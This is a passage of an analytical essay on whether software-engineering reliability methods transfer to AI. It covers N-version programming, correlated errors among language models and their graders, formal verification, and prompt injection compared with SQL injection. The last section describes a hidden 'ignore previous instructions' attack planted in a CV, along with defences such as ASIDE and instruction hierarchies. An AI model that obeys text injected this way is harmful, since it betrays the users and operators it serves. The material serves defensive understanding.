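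Coverage does not transfer to the model itself as a measure of how thorough the tests are. That use requires internal parts that divide behaviour into groups of similar cases, and nobody yet knows how to supply them. Interpretability research could change this conclusion. It is unclear whether coverage can usefully guide the generation of new tests, because Ren and colleagues measured a gain on only a few older models.

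Engineers use coverage as a stand-in for the faults their tests have missed, which they can't count. It is useful only if it tracks those faults, and how well it does so can differ between settings. Neuron coverage took its name and percentage form from code coverage, but researchers had to test separately whether it still tracked faults, and they found that it mostly didn't. Similarly, the number of prompts or categories of harm in a company's safety tests is evidence of safety only if models tested more thoroughly by that count fail less often in use.

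## Running several independently built versions

Testing and coverage help engineers find faults before release, and redundancy is supposed to stop the remaining ones from causing failures. Running two copies of one program gives little protection against faults in its design, because both copies contain them, as the two units on Ariane 5 did. In N-version programming, several teams each write their own version of a program from one specification, without talking to each other. The system runs all the versions and uses the answer that most of them give.

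If the versions fail independently, their failure probabilities multiply. Suppose each of three versions fails on a share *p* of inputs. A majority vote fails when at least two of them do, which has probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³

If *p* is one in a thousand, this is about three in a million. If either of two versions can shut down a reactor on its own, the shutdown fails only when both do, with probability *p*², or one in a million. Independence would also greatly reduce the testing needed, because about 3,000 trials of each version without a failure could support a claim that would otherwise require about three million. Some advocates hoped to spend less on testing each version, and one suggestion was to buy programs by mail order from hobbyists.

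### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, suspected that people make the same mistakes even when they work apart. They had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not to discuss the project with each other. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have removed the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and counted a failure whenever a program's result differed from that of a separate program that had already been through several million tests.

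The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. To test independence, Knight and Leveson took each version's own failure rate and calculated the chance that two or more would fail on the same input:

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P₀ − P₁

Here P₀ is the chance that no version fails, and P₁ is the chance that exactly one fails. If the versions fail independently, P₀ is the product of their success rates. By this calculation, about 126 of the million inputs should have caused two or more versions to fail. In fact 1,255 did, roughly 100 standard deviations more than expected. Eight versions failed together on two of the inputs.

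About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For instance, each program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the other two points seen from any one of them are either in the same direction or in opposite directions, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. The specification was clear on this, and a common teacher could not explain the shared faults, since all those the researchers analysed appeared in versions written by students at both universities.

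Algirdas Avižienis, who helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the student programmers had worked too casually, that the program was too small, and that 200 tests were too few. A rigorous process, they said, would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. In their own experiment with six versions, they removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair among them.

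Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults was the wrong test. A voting system fails when versions fail on the same input, which can happen even when their faults are different. Their critics hadn't tested for independence, and the critics' specification had prescribed many of the algorithms, leaving the programmers less room to differ. A NASA-led study of 20 programs, developed by a method close to the one the critics recommended, had also rejected the assumption that versions fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) mentions a later partial replication by Hatton with the same outcome. These findings make it hard to blame the result on careless students, although they give little indication of how large the effect would be in a big industrial system.

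Voting still made failures about 17 times rarer. The average version failed on 0.07% of inputs, and the average group of three on 0.004%. But the versions' failure rates imply that voting would have made failures over 600 times rarer if the versions had failed independently. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) add in *Modelling software design diversity* that some groups of three did considerably worse than some single programs, so a gain on average doesn't guarantee a gain for a particular system.

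### Why separate teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out why independent work doesn't produce independent failures. Imagine every program that the available programmers might write for a given specification. Let θ(x) be the share of these programs that fail on input *x*, which later authors call the difficulty of *x*. If two programs are picked at random, the chance that both fail on that input is θ(x)². The chance that both fail on a random input is the average of this over all inputs, written E[θ²]. Since the variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average,

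P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is what independence predicts. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult.

Suppose every version has a 50% chance of failing on the same 1% of inputs and never fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 0.5% of inputs overall. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs. They actually fail together on 1% × 0.5², or 0.25%, which is a hundred times as often. This happens even if the teams work entirely separately, because when one version fails, the input must be one of the hard ones, and the other version's chance of failing rises from 0.5% to 50%.

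Adding versions can even make failure more likely. On an input that 60% of programs get wrong, a single program has a 60% chance of failing, but a majority vote of three has a 65% chance, and the figure approaches 100% as more versions are added. Even when no input is that hard, adding versions can reduce the failure rate slowly. For one plausible distribution of difficulty, Eckhardt and Lee calculated that getting the failure rate below one in a billion would take 17 versions, compared with five if the versions failed independently.

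Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the formula becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is negative if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. In the example above, if method B had trouble with a different 1% of inputs from method A, the two versions would never fail together. So versions built by different methods could in principle fail together less often than if they failed independently. But a different method may also be a worse one, and Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. The covariance in Knight and Leveson's data was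 positive.

Engineers have drawn different conclusions from this. Airbus used independently built versions of the flight control software in its A320, though the aircraft's certification did not depend on them. Boeing decided against doing so for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that catch errors in the requirements.

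### Shared errors among language models

A company can now get several versions of an answer by asking several language models, which costs far less than hiring several teams. Whether this helps depends on how often the models are wrong on the same questions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models and about 14,000 questions, each with three wrong options, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In a second set of 349 models, with more options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Even unrelated models would agree more often than random picking suggests, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. The measure also leaves out how often both models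 are wrong. But it shows that models often agree when both are wrong, so their agreement is poor evidence that they are right.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy, since two good models will agree often just by being right. It is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

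Expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree if each spread its errors evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are each right 90% of the time on four-option questions, it would be 0.9² + 0.1²/3, or 81.3%. If they actually agreed on 88%, κ would be about 0.36, where 0 means independence and 1 means complete agreement. Observed agreement is calculated from the probability each model gives to each option, so a narrow preference counts for less than a firm one. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each band. They found that models in the more accurate bands made more similar errors.

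If models' mistakes continue to become more alike as the models improve, voting will help least with the best models. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern, even between models with different developers and architectures. Part of it may be an artefact, because if the official answer to a question is wrong, all the good models will be marked wrong together. Goel and colleagues found that harder questions affected the trend only slightly.

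In a close counterpart to Knight and Leveson's experiment, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, 2026) had 12 models solve 224 programming problems in five languages. When one program fails 4 of 10 tests and another fails 5, they should share about two failures by chance. On average, 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance, and 72% did on unusual inputs, such as the largest allowed values. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain possible if failures were independent. When all five came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Changing the wording of the prompt made almost no difference.

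Other results vary widely. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Ron and colleagues in which voting among three programs written by AI agents cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), by contrast, a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the models that were wrong mostly chose the same wrong option and often outvoted those that were right. The comparison slightly disadvantages voting, since the 15 included weaker models that could have been left out.

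### Where the shared errors come from

Language models can have much more in common than programmers do, who share a schooling and some habits of thought. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* lists overlapping public training data, shared base models, and shared test suites that developers use to judge their work. Developers also train models on the outputs of other models, a practice called distillation, which can pass on errors along with skills.

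Kim and colleagues found that, in their larger set of models, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. But models from different companies can still give the same wrong answers. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no published connection between them.

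Engineers can choose models better by first measuring how different they are. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) estimates how differently two models generate their outputs, partly from how well a compression program can exploit similarities between them. Pairs that differed more on this measure tended to fail together less often in all ten groups of benchmarks, even after the analysis controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The association was modest, about −0.22 on average, so engineers can use the measure to help choose between pairs but not to certify that a pair is independent.

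Choosing different models does not help if the fault is in the input they share. If a company's refund policy leaves out the card rule, every model that reads it may refuse the same customers, and a vote among them would then not reveal the error.

### Models that grade other models

Developers often use one model to grade or check another, because people are slow and expensive. This is a two-version system in which the second version checks the first for errors. Suppose a model gives wrong answers to 10% of questions, and the grader would miss 10% of those wrong answers if its errors were unrelated to the model's. Then 1% of all answers would be wrong and still pass. If the grader shares half of the model's errors and accepts those answers, at least 5% of all answers would be wrong and still pass, and the measured error rate would be at most half the true rate.

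Kim and colleagues simulated this by using each grader's own answers as the answer key. Graders overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. They underestimated the accuracy of stronger models, because a grader that has the wrong answer marks the right one as a mistake.

Goel and colleagues had nine models grade written answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct, and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama had done better, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%. All nine graders gave higher scores to models that made errors similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. They call this a correlation because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing its abilities.

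Using a grader from another company is therefore a sensible precaution that may not achieve much. It is better to have people check a sample of the grades, including those for answers the grader accepted, and to correct for the errors they find. Shared errors also matter less when the grader can test an answer instead of relying on its own knowledge, for instance by running a program to see whether it works.

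### Different sensors and different methods

Supporters of redundancy can reply that these experiments gave every version the same input and asked for the same kind of reasoning. Aircraft have long carried instruments that measure speed or altitude by different physical principles. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, has similarly proposed that self-driving cars use separate models, each building its own picture of the road from a different set of sensors, and plan for the worst case among them. Low sun can blind a camera without affecting a radar, so conditions that are hard for one model may well be easy for another.

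Littlewood and Miller's formula favours this strategy, and it is probably the best prospect for redundancy in learned systems, but it still doesn't justify multiplying the failure rates. Littlewood and colleagues point out that different sensors make physical failures less related, but that the software interpreting the signals may still have trouble with the same situations. Both models could fail on an overturned lorry if neither was trained on one. Suppose each model misses one obstacle in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would miss the same obstacle one time in a million. If just one obstacle in 10,000 is of a kind that both always miss, the joint rate is about a hundred times higher. Planning for the worst case also means that the car will brake whenever any model detects an obstacle that isn't there.

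Varying the input takes less work than building several versions. Ammann and Knight took inputs on which Knight and Leveson's programs had failed, changed them slightly and ran the programs again. The programs failed again between 0% and 99% of the time, depending on the fault. Rephrasing a question to a language model relies on the same idea, and its value probably depends just as much on the kind of error.

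### Verdict

The warning against assuming that versions fail independently applies unchanged to advanced AI. Eckhardt and Lee's derivation requires only that some inputs cause more versions to fail than others do, which is as true of language models as of programs. The warning applies equally to conventional code that models have written.

The size of the benefit does not carry over to language models. The 17-fold improvement in Knight and Leveson's experiment depended on which inputs their students found hard, and language models fail on different inputs, for partly different reasons. Re-weighting the inputs can't correct for this, because the versions themselves also fail differently. A company has to measure how often its own models fail together on realistic inputs, and measure again whenever it replaces one. If joint failures must be extremely rare, measuring them again requires too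 many trials, and Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level.

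## Proving that a system meets its specification

A machine-checked proof might succeed where testing and redundancy can't, because it covers every input. For the refund program, engineers would write down the shop's rule precisely, then prove that the code follows it for every possible date and customer. If the code contained the day-30 fault, nobody could complete the proof. A proof also needs no operational profile, so a change in the mix of inputs, such as more customers coming back on day 30, can't weaken it.

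But a proof only shows that a program matches its specification. If the shop forgot to write down the card rule, engineers could prove that a program meets its specification even though it turns card customers away.

### What the seL4 proof establishes

The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a fault in it can compromise everything else on the machine. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the kernel's C code does only what an abstract specification allows. They wrote the proof by hand, and a program called a proof assistant checked every step.

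The proof treats the specification and the code as two machines that move from state to state. Suppose the code is in state *s*, which corresponds to state σ in the specification. If the code can move to *s*′, the specification must allow a move from σ to some σ′ that corresponds to *s*′. If this holds for every possible step, and the two machines start in corresponding states, the code can never do anything the specification rules out. As long as the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel therefore never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop. The model allows programs running on the kernel to do anything, so the result also covers malicious ones.

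Most of the work went into more than 150 invariants, facts that must stay true whatever the kernel does. One is that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the expected kind. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and the proof has about 200,000 lines. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, while the proof took about 20, including 9 spent on general tools and methods. Klein and colleagues expected that a similar proof for a new kernel would take 6 person-years. Student projects and a port to another processor had already found 16 defects in the C code, and the proof found another 144.

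The proof covered 7,500 lines of C but not the code that starts the kernel, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. Klein and colleagues also assumed that the compiler, the hardware and 600 lines of assembly code were correct. Later work has removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors, according to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The seL4 project reports that in more than 15 years of tests and use, nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code, while people have found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel. This is the project's own record, but the contrast is what one would expect if the proof works.

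### Two tests of whether proof pays

Outsiders have also looked for faults in verified software. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. If the results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. This method misses any error that all the compilers share, but Yang and colleagues, unlike Knight and Leveson, never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

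One of these compilers was CompCert, most of which has a machine-checked proof. It had six wrong-code bugs in an early stage that the proof didn't cover. Two more arose because the formal description of the target processor left out a limit on the size of a number. After about six years of processor time, Yang and colleagues had found no bugs in the stages of CompCert that optimise the code, where the other compilers had many. CompCert optimises less aggressively than its main rivals, so it has fewer chances to go wrong, but that alone would hardly explain finding none.

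*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three verified research systems in which several servers keep shared data consistent. The study found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the thin layer of code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in the specifications. Two of the tool bugs could make the tools accept incorrect programs. In one system, the developers had assumed that a single network read would return a client's whole request. The server crashed when only part of the request had arrived.

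More than eight months of searching turned up no bugs in the verified protocols themselves, whereas mature unverified systems have many protocol bugs. Jones (2017), writing on a mailing list about system safety, objected to this comparison, arguing that the useful question is which technique produces the most reliable software for a given amount of money and effort. Neither study answers that question. A team that spent 20 person-years testing and reviewing 7,500 lines of C would probably find many faults too, but it couldn't show that none were left.

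### What a proof needs

The support factors in these cases seem to include a precise written statement of what the system should do and code with an exact meaning. Ordinary C doesn't always have an exact meaning. Its 1999 standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, after which a program may do anything, so Klein and colleagues had to define the meaning of the part of C they used.

The third factor is a sound model of the surroundings, meaning one that includes everything that can really happen. Most of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found came from unsound models. For example, engineers could have tried to prove that Ariane 5's conversion of horizontal velocity never overflowed, but they would have needed to state the range of velocities. If they had used Ariane 4's range, the proof would have succeeded and the rocket would still have been lost.

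### Small networks with a stated range of inputs

A trained network's weights come from data, but once training ends they define an exact, fixed calculation. If someone can state a property and a range of inputs, a verifier can try to prove that the property holds for every input in that range.

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, is the standard example. The version that researchers use has 45 small neural networks. Each takes five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, scores five possible pieces of advice, such as turning left, and gives the one with the lowest score. One property requires that the network never choose "clear of conflict" when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft.

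Testers can't try every combination of distances and speeds, so a verifier calculates bounds on the network's output for whole ranges of inputs. Suppose a tiny network has one input *x* between 0 and 1. Its two neurons compute max(0, 2*x* − 1) and max(0, 1 − *x*), and its output is their sum. We want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron lies between 0 and 1, so the sum is at most 2, which is too loose a bound to prove this. If we split the range at 0.5, the first neuron is 0 in the lower half, so the output there is at most 1. In the upper half, the second neuron is at most 0.5, so the output is at most 1.5.

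The true maximum is only 1. The bound is loose because it allows both neurons to be large at once, which can't happen. More splitting tightens such bounds, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. As *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains, the general problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. Tools that scale to large networks usually leave some cases undecided.

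Verification tools have still improved a lot. Some of the ACAS Xu proofs originally took days, and others never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools each settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds per case. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47. In the competition's main track, the best tool settled 3,164 of 3,373 cases.

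The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters each. The largest network in the competition has 138 million, but it is an image classifier, and the only property to verify is that changing some pixels slightly won't change the label. That property is easy to specify, but it doesn't guarantee that the label was right. The competition's two image classifiers that use the transformer, the architecture behind language models, have fewer than 80,000 parameters, and their designers simplified them to make them easier to verify.

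Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One image classifier in the competition was right on 83.5% of test images, and a verifier could prove for 66% of the images that it would stay right if every pixel changed by up to 2/255 of its range. For a version trained for changes four times as large, the figures were 57% and 35%. Ordinary classifiers get more than 95% of these images right.

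Verifiers are software and have bugs too. The competition organisers recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples from the tool that came fourth. They can expose a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, so they want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check, as seL4's proof assistant can. Rounding is another weakness. Many tools model networks using exact arithmetic, but real networks round their numbers, which can matter when an output is very close to the limit.

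Even a perfect proof about ACAS Xu would cover only the advice it gives. To show that two aircraft won't collide, engineers would also need a sound model of how the aircraft move and how quickly they respond to that advice.

### Language models and the missing specification

Language models are much larger, and their inputs are harder to describe as a range. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) considers a verifier that can only send texts to a model and read the answers. To prove something about the model's answers to all texts up to a given length, the verifier may have to try every text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10^50 texts of ten fragments.

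A verifier that uses a model's weights can avoid testing every possible text, but progress has been modest. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves bounds on attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. Attention is the step that determines how much each word draws on the others. The bounds hold for small neighbourhoods of particular inputs and don't extend to what the whole model writes.

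Another approach is to verify a small classifier that works on a language model's output. In one of the competition's benchmarks, a network with about 4,000 parameters recognises when users ask whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The benchmark's designers reworded each question in many ways and drew a box around the resulting lists. The verifier then tries to prove that the classifier is right everywhere in the box. But a new rewording can fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the language model.

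Faster verifiers might eventually overcome the problem of size, but they wouldn't help prove the property people care about most, that the model causes no harm. An explanation of how a poison works may help a doctor or a murderer, so whether it does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next. Developers could replace "harmful" with "rejected by our harm classifier", which is precise enough to prove things about, but they would then prove only that the model satisfies the classifier, even where the classifier is wrong.

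Heidy Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (March 2023) makes the related argument that developers of general-purpose models haven't defined the conditions under which the models are supposed to work, and that this makes their risks intractable to assess. Khlaaf also distinguishes a system's purpose from its safety requirements. A self-driving car might have to get into the right lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement would be that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another driver, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or swerve at more than 2 metres per second squared. Engineers can write this requirement because they know what cars do on roads, but nobody has a comparable list of requirements for a chatbot that anyone may ask about anything.

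### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed to build what is missing, under the name "guaranteed safe AI". Their approach has three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions affect the world, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Because the world is uncertain, the guarantee can be a limit on probability. If *W* is the set of possible worlds that the model allows, the verifier would have to show that

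P_w(harm) ≤ ε, for every w in W

Critics doubt that anyone can make the world model accurate enough, and the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found support that doubt. The developers of those systems had to model a computer network, which people built and documented, yet they overlooked that it can lose or duplicate messages. A world model for an AI system that gives medical advice would have to cover human bodies and decisions.

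Supporters reply that a world model can leave out most details and doesn't have to predict what will happen, as long as it includes what does happen among the possibilities. The seL4 proof already works this way, since it allows for any behavior by user programs and assumes as little as possible about the hardware. Supporters also suggest watching the system in use and switching to a simpler, safer controller if events stop matching the world model.

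This reply seems good for systems with a limited job in a well-understood setting, such as controlling a power plant, but it is weaker for a general assistant. The more possibilities *W* includes, the less a system can do without breaking the limit in at least one of them. If *W* includes readers who can turn almost any technical answer into a weapon, an assistant can pass only by giving no technical answers. In addition, a safer controller helps only if there is still time to act, and nobody can take back a dangerous answer once someone has read it.

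### Whether conventional software met the ideal

Shaw doubts that proof was ever the right standard. In her July 2026 keynote, she argues that traditional software had a logical foundation but generative AI has a statistical one, so engineers can give only probabilistic assurances about its results. She is right in practice about open-ended language models, but her claim goes too far if applied to all trained systems, since people have proved properties of ACAS Xu's networks, which also learned from data.

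She also argues that software engineers have seldom met their own ideal of correctness. They usually work from specifications that leave a lot out, and stop when the result is good enough for the job. She retells a case from a semiconductor plant, where an engineer changed some internal data that his measuring program collected. Other teams complained because they had started to depend on that data without telling him. A proof that the program met its specification would not have helped them.

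If Shaw is right, comparing language models with an ideal of proven software is misleading, because most conventional programs never came close to that ideal. The real difference is that a conventional team can pick out a small, critical part of a program and prove it correct when the stakes justify the effort, while a team that trains a language model can't yet do the same to rule out harmful answers.

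Shaw would replace the complete specification with a list she calls "credentials". Each entry gives a property, its value, how much confidence that value deserves and where it came from. A company could then record a proven limit on refunds alongside a measured rate of bad advice. The proof would be one kind of evidence in a safety case.

### The software around a model

Proof is easiest to reuse in the code that limits what a model can do. Suppose a language model reads customers' complaints and proposes refunds, but a small conventional program makes the payments. Engineers could prove that this program pays only when the date and the payment record satisfy the shop's rule. They would assume that the model may propose anything, just as seL4's designers assumed that the programs running on it may do anything. No wording of a complaint could then get an ineligible customer a refund, provided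 the model can't alter the records, though the model might still give customers false information. The same method works for any limit that code can enforce, including an exact separation of data from commands where the design has one.

Cost has been the main obstacle to formal verification. An undated document from Trustworthy Systems puts the cost of verified high-assurance software at $200 to $400 per line. Language models are starting to lower this cost by writing the parts of a proof that used to take experts a long time. Unreliable models are well suited to this work because a checker can reject a proof that doesn't work.

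In *ConVer* (2026), language models write "contracts", which state what each part of a program requires and what it guarantees. On 11 programs from a set of verification challenges, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded with 7, the same number as when the researchers configured the system by hand. On 24 harder programs, this approach raised the success rate from 42% to 62% with the best of three models, and more capable models did better. All three were well below the leading models of 2026, so these figures probably understate what is now possible.

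AI can also build the verifiers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had Claude Code write a verifier called Vibecheck over two months. Vibecheck came second in the 2026 competition, settling 3,108 cases, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

As proofs get easier to produce, more of the remaining risk lies in the specification. A model that writes both the code and the specification could make the same mistake about a refund rule in both, and the proof checker would accept the result. People still have to read the top-level specification and decide whether it describes what they want.

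### Verdict

The lesson applies unchanged to small neural networks if engineers can state the property to be proved and the range of inputs. The proof then covers the network's calculation, as seL4's proof covers its code, and engineers must check the surroundings separately.

Proving that a system meets its specification does not carry over to the claim that a general-purpose language model causes no harm. Nobody knows how to write the specification for that claim, so a faster verifier wouldn't help. Guaranteed safe AI could move some narrower systems into the group that needs a redesign, but it is not yet known whether it can do so outside well-understood physical settings.

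The lesson applies unchanged to the conventional software around a model, including Fonseca and colleagues' warning about the places where verified code connects to unverified components. In an AI product, one of those places is the connection to the model, so engineers should test that connection even after proving that the rest meets its specification.

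## Keeping instructions apart from data

The payment program in the refund example protects the shop whatever the language model proposes. This protection is necessary because a model may follow instructions hidden in text it was only supposed to read, such as a customer's complaint. Databases had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, and engineers found a remedy that works wherever programmers use it.

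### How a parameterised query works

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose the shop's staff can look up a customer's address by typing a surname. The simplest program takes the beginning of a command, adds whatever the person typed, and closes the quotation mark:

SELECT address FROM customers WHERE surname = 'Smith'

This works for Smith but not for O'Brien. The apostrophe ends the quotation early, so the database treats O as the surname and the rest of the name as part of the command. Here that only causes an error message. But someone who chose the text carefully could finish the command in a way the programmer never intended, and perhaps read or change other customers' records.

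With a parameterised query, the program first sends the command with a placeholder where the surname will go:

SELECT address FROM customers WHERE surname = ?

The database works out the structure of this command and decides which operations to carry out before it takes the surname. It then compares the surname, as a separate value, with the surnames in the table, so the apostrophe in O'Brien causes no trouble. If somebody types an entire SQL command into the box, the database looks for a customer whose surname matches that text.

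A parameterised query doesn't require anyone to recognise an attack. Programmers can also try to clean the text, for instance by marking every apostrophe as part of a name. In *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), the US agencies CISA and the FBI say that such cleaning methods are brittle and can often be bypassed.

People first described SQL injection in the 1990s, and the database system MySQL introduced the remedy in 2004. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C says attacks peaked around 2010. After a decade of breaches, developers adopted safer defaults, and David C says the flaw is now rare in websites. CISA and the FBI, however, called it "still a prevalent class of vulnerability" after attackers used it against a file transfer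 product, affecting thousands of organisations. They blamed developers who hadn't used the remedy, and reported no case in which the remedy failed.

The remedy depends mainly on a component that processes commands and data differently and enforces the difference. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that a database can do this because SQL has a grammar. The remedy also relies on the fact that there is never a good reason for a surname to change what the database does, which is so obvious that programmers seldom mention it.

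### One stream of tokens

David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a language model to judge whether each CV meets a job's requirements. One candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, it has treated data as an instruction. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out the parallel with SQL injection when he named this attack "prompt injection" in 2022.

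David C considers the parallel with SQL injection dangerous because it suggests that prompt injection must have a similar remedy. The recruiter thinks of the request and the CV as separate, but the model receives them as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and predicts the next token from all the earlier ones. A database finishes reading the command before it accepts values, but the model's calculation has no equivalent step. Developers can put markers around the CV, and the model may have learned to take account of them, but nothing forces it to. David C therefore thinks that engineers may never be able to remove prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

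David C suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In a confused deputy attack, someone who lacks permission to do something tricks a program that has permission into doing it. Engineers can usually fix such a program, but he argues that with a language model they can only make attacks less likely and less harmful. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool. In June 2026, a researcher from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

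The single stream can't be the whole explanation, though, because ordinary computers also keep instructions and data in the same memory. Engineers made them safer by preventing the processor from executing regions marked as data. Perhaps they could mark tokens in a similar way.

### Marking and ranking text inside the model

The simplest attempts to keep instructions apart from data only add more text. One defence in *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, puts the user's task in brackets and reminds the model to follow only the bracketed instruction. The software repeats this reminder after everything the model reads, but the reminder enters the same stream as the text it is meant to guard against.

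*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the model itself. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers. For data tokens, ASIDE groups these numbers into pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, turning (*a*, *b*) into (−*b*, *a*). The model therefore receives different numbers for a word in a CV than for the same word in the recruiter's request. The surrounding software chooses which tokens to rotate, so nothing a candidate writes can change that choice.

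The researchers then trained several small models with ASIDE on ordinary tasks, without showing them any attacks, and compared them with models that had only text markers and an explanatory prompt. On average, ASIDE lowered the share of successful attacks from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45% to 36% on another. Some attacks still succeeded because ASIDE does only part of what a processor does with protected memory. It marks data reliably, but the model still has to learn how to treat the marked data, whereas a processor enforces the restriction itself.

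OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by source. System messages come first, followed by those from the application's developer, the user, and finally tools, which include any web pages or files the model reads. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that the *i*-th source allows, counting from the top. Then

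Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any response satisfies both, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

The model follows a lower-ranked source only as far as the higher-ranked ones permit. Taken literally, this rule would still let a web page add an action that nobody had forbidden, such as sending a copy of a file to a stranger. The developer would have to forbid that in a higher-ranked instruction.

To train GPT-5-Mini in this rule, Guo and colleagues had another model write conflicting instructions, try them on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, and revise them. A short program checked whether each response obeyed the higher-ranking source. The average share of responses that did so rose from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests. The share rose from 63.8% to 88.2% against people who adapted their attacks to the model. The model did as well as before on a set of hard science questions, but its win rate against an older model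 in ordinary conversations fell from 71% to 66%.

These results suggest that work on the models is useful, which is consistent with the NCSC's argument. Cutting successful attacks by two thirds is a big help to anyone who runs such a system, and future models may do better. But nobody would accept a database that ran 12% of the commands people typed into the surname box. A trained model's protection also depends on how the text is worded, unlike a database's.

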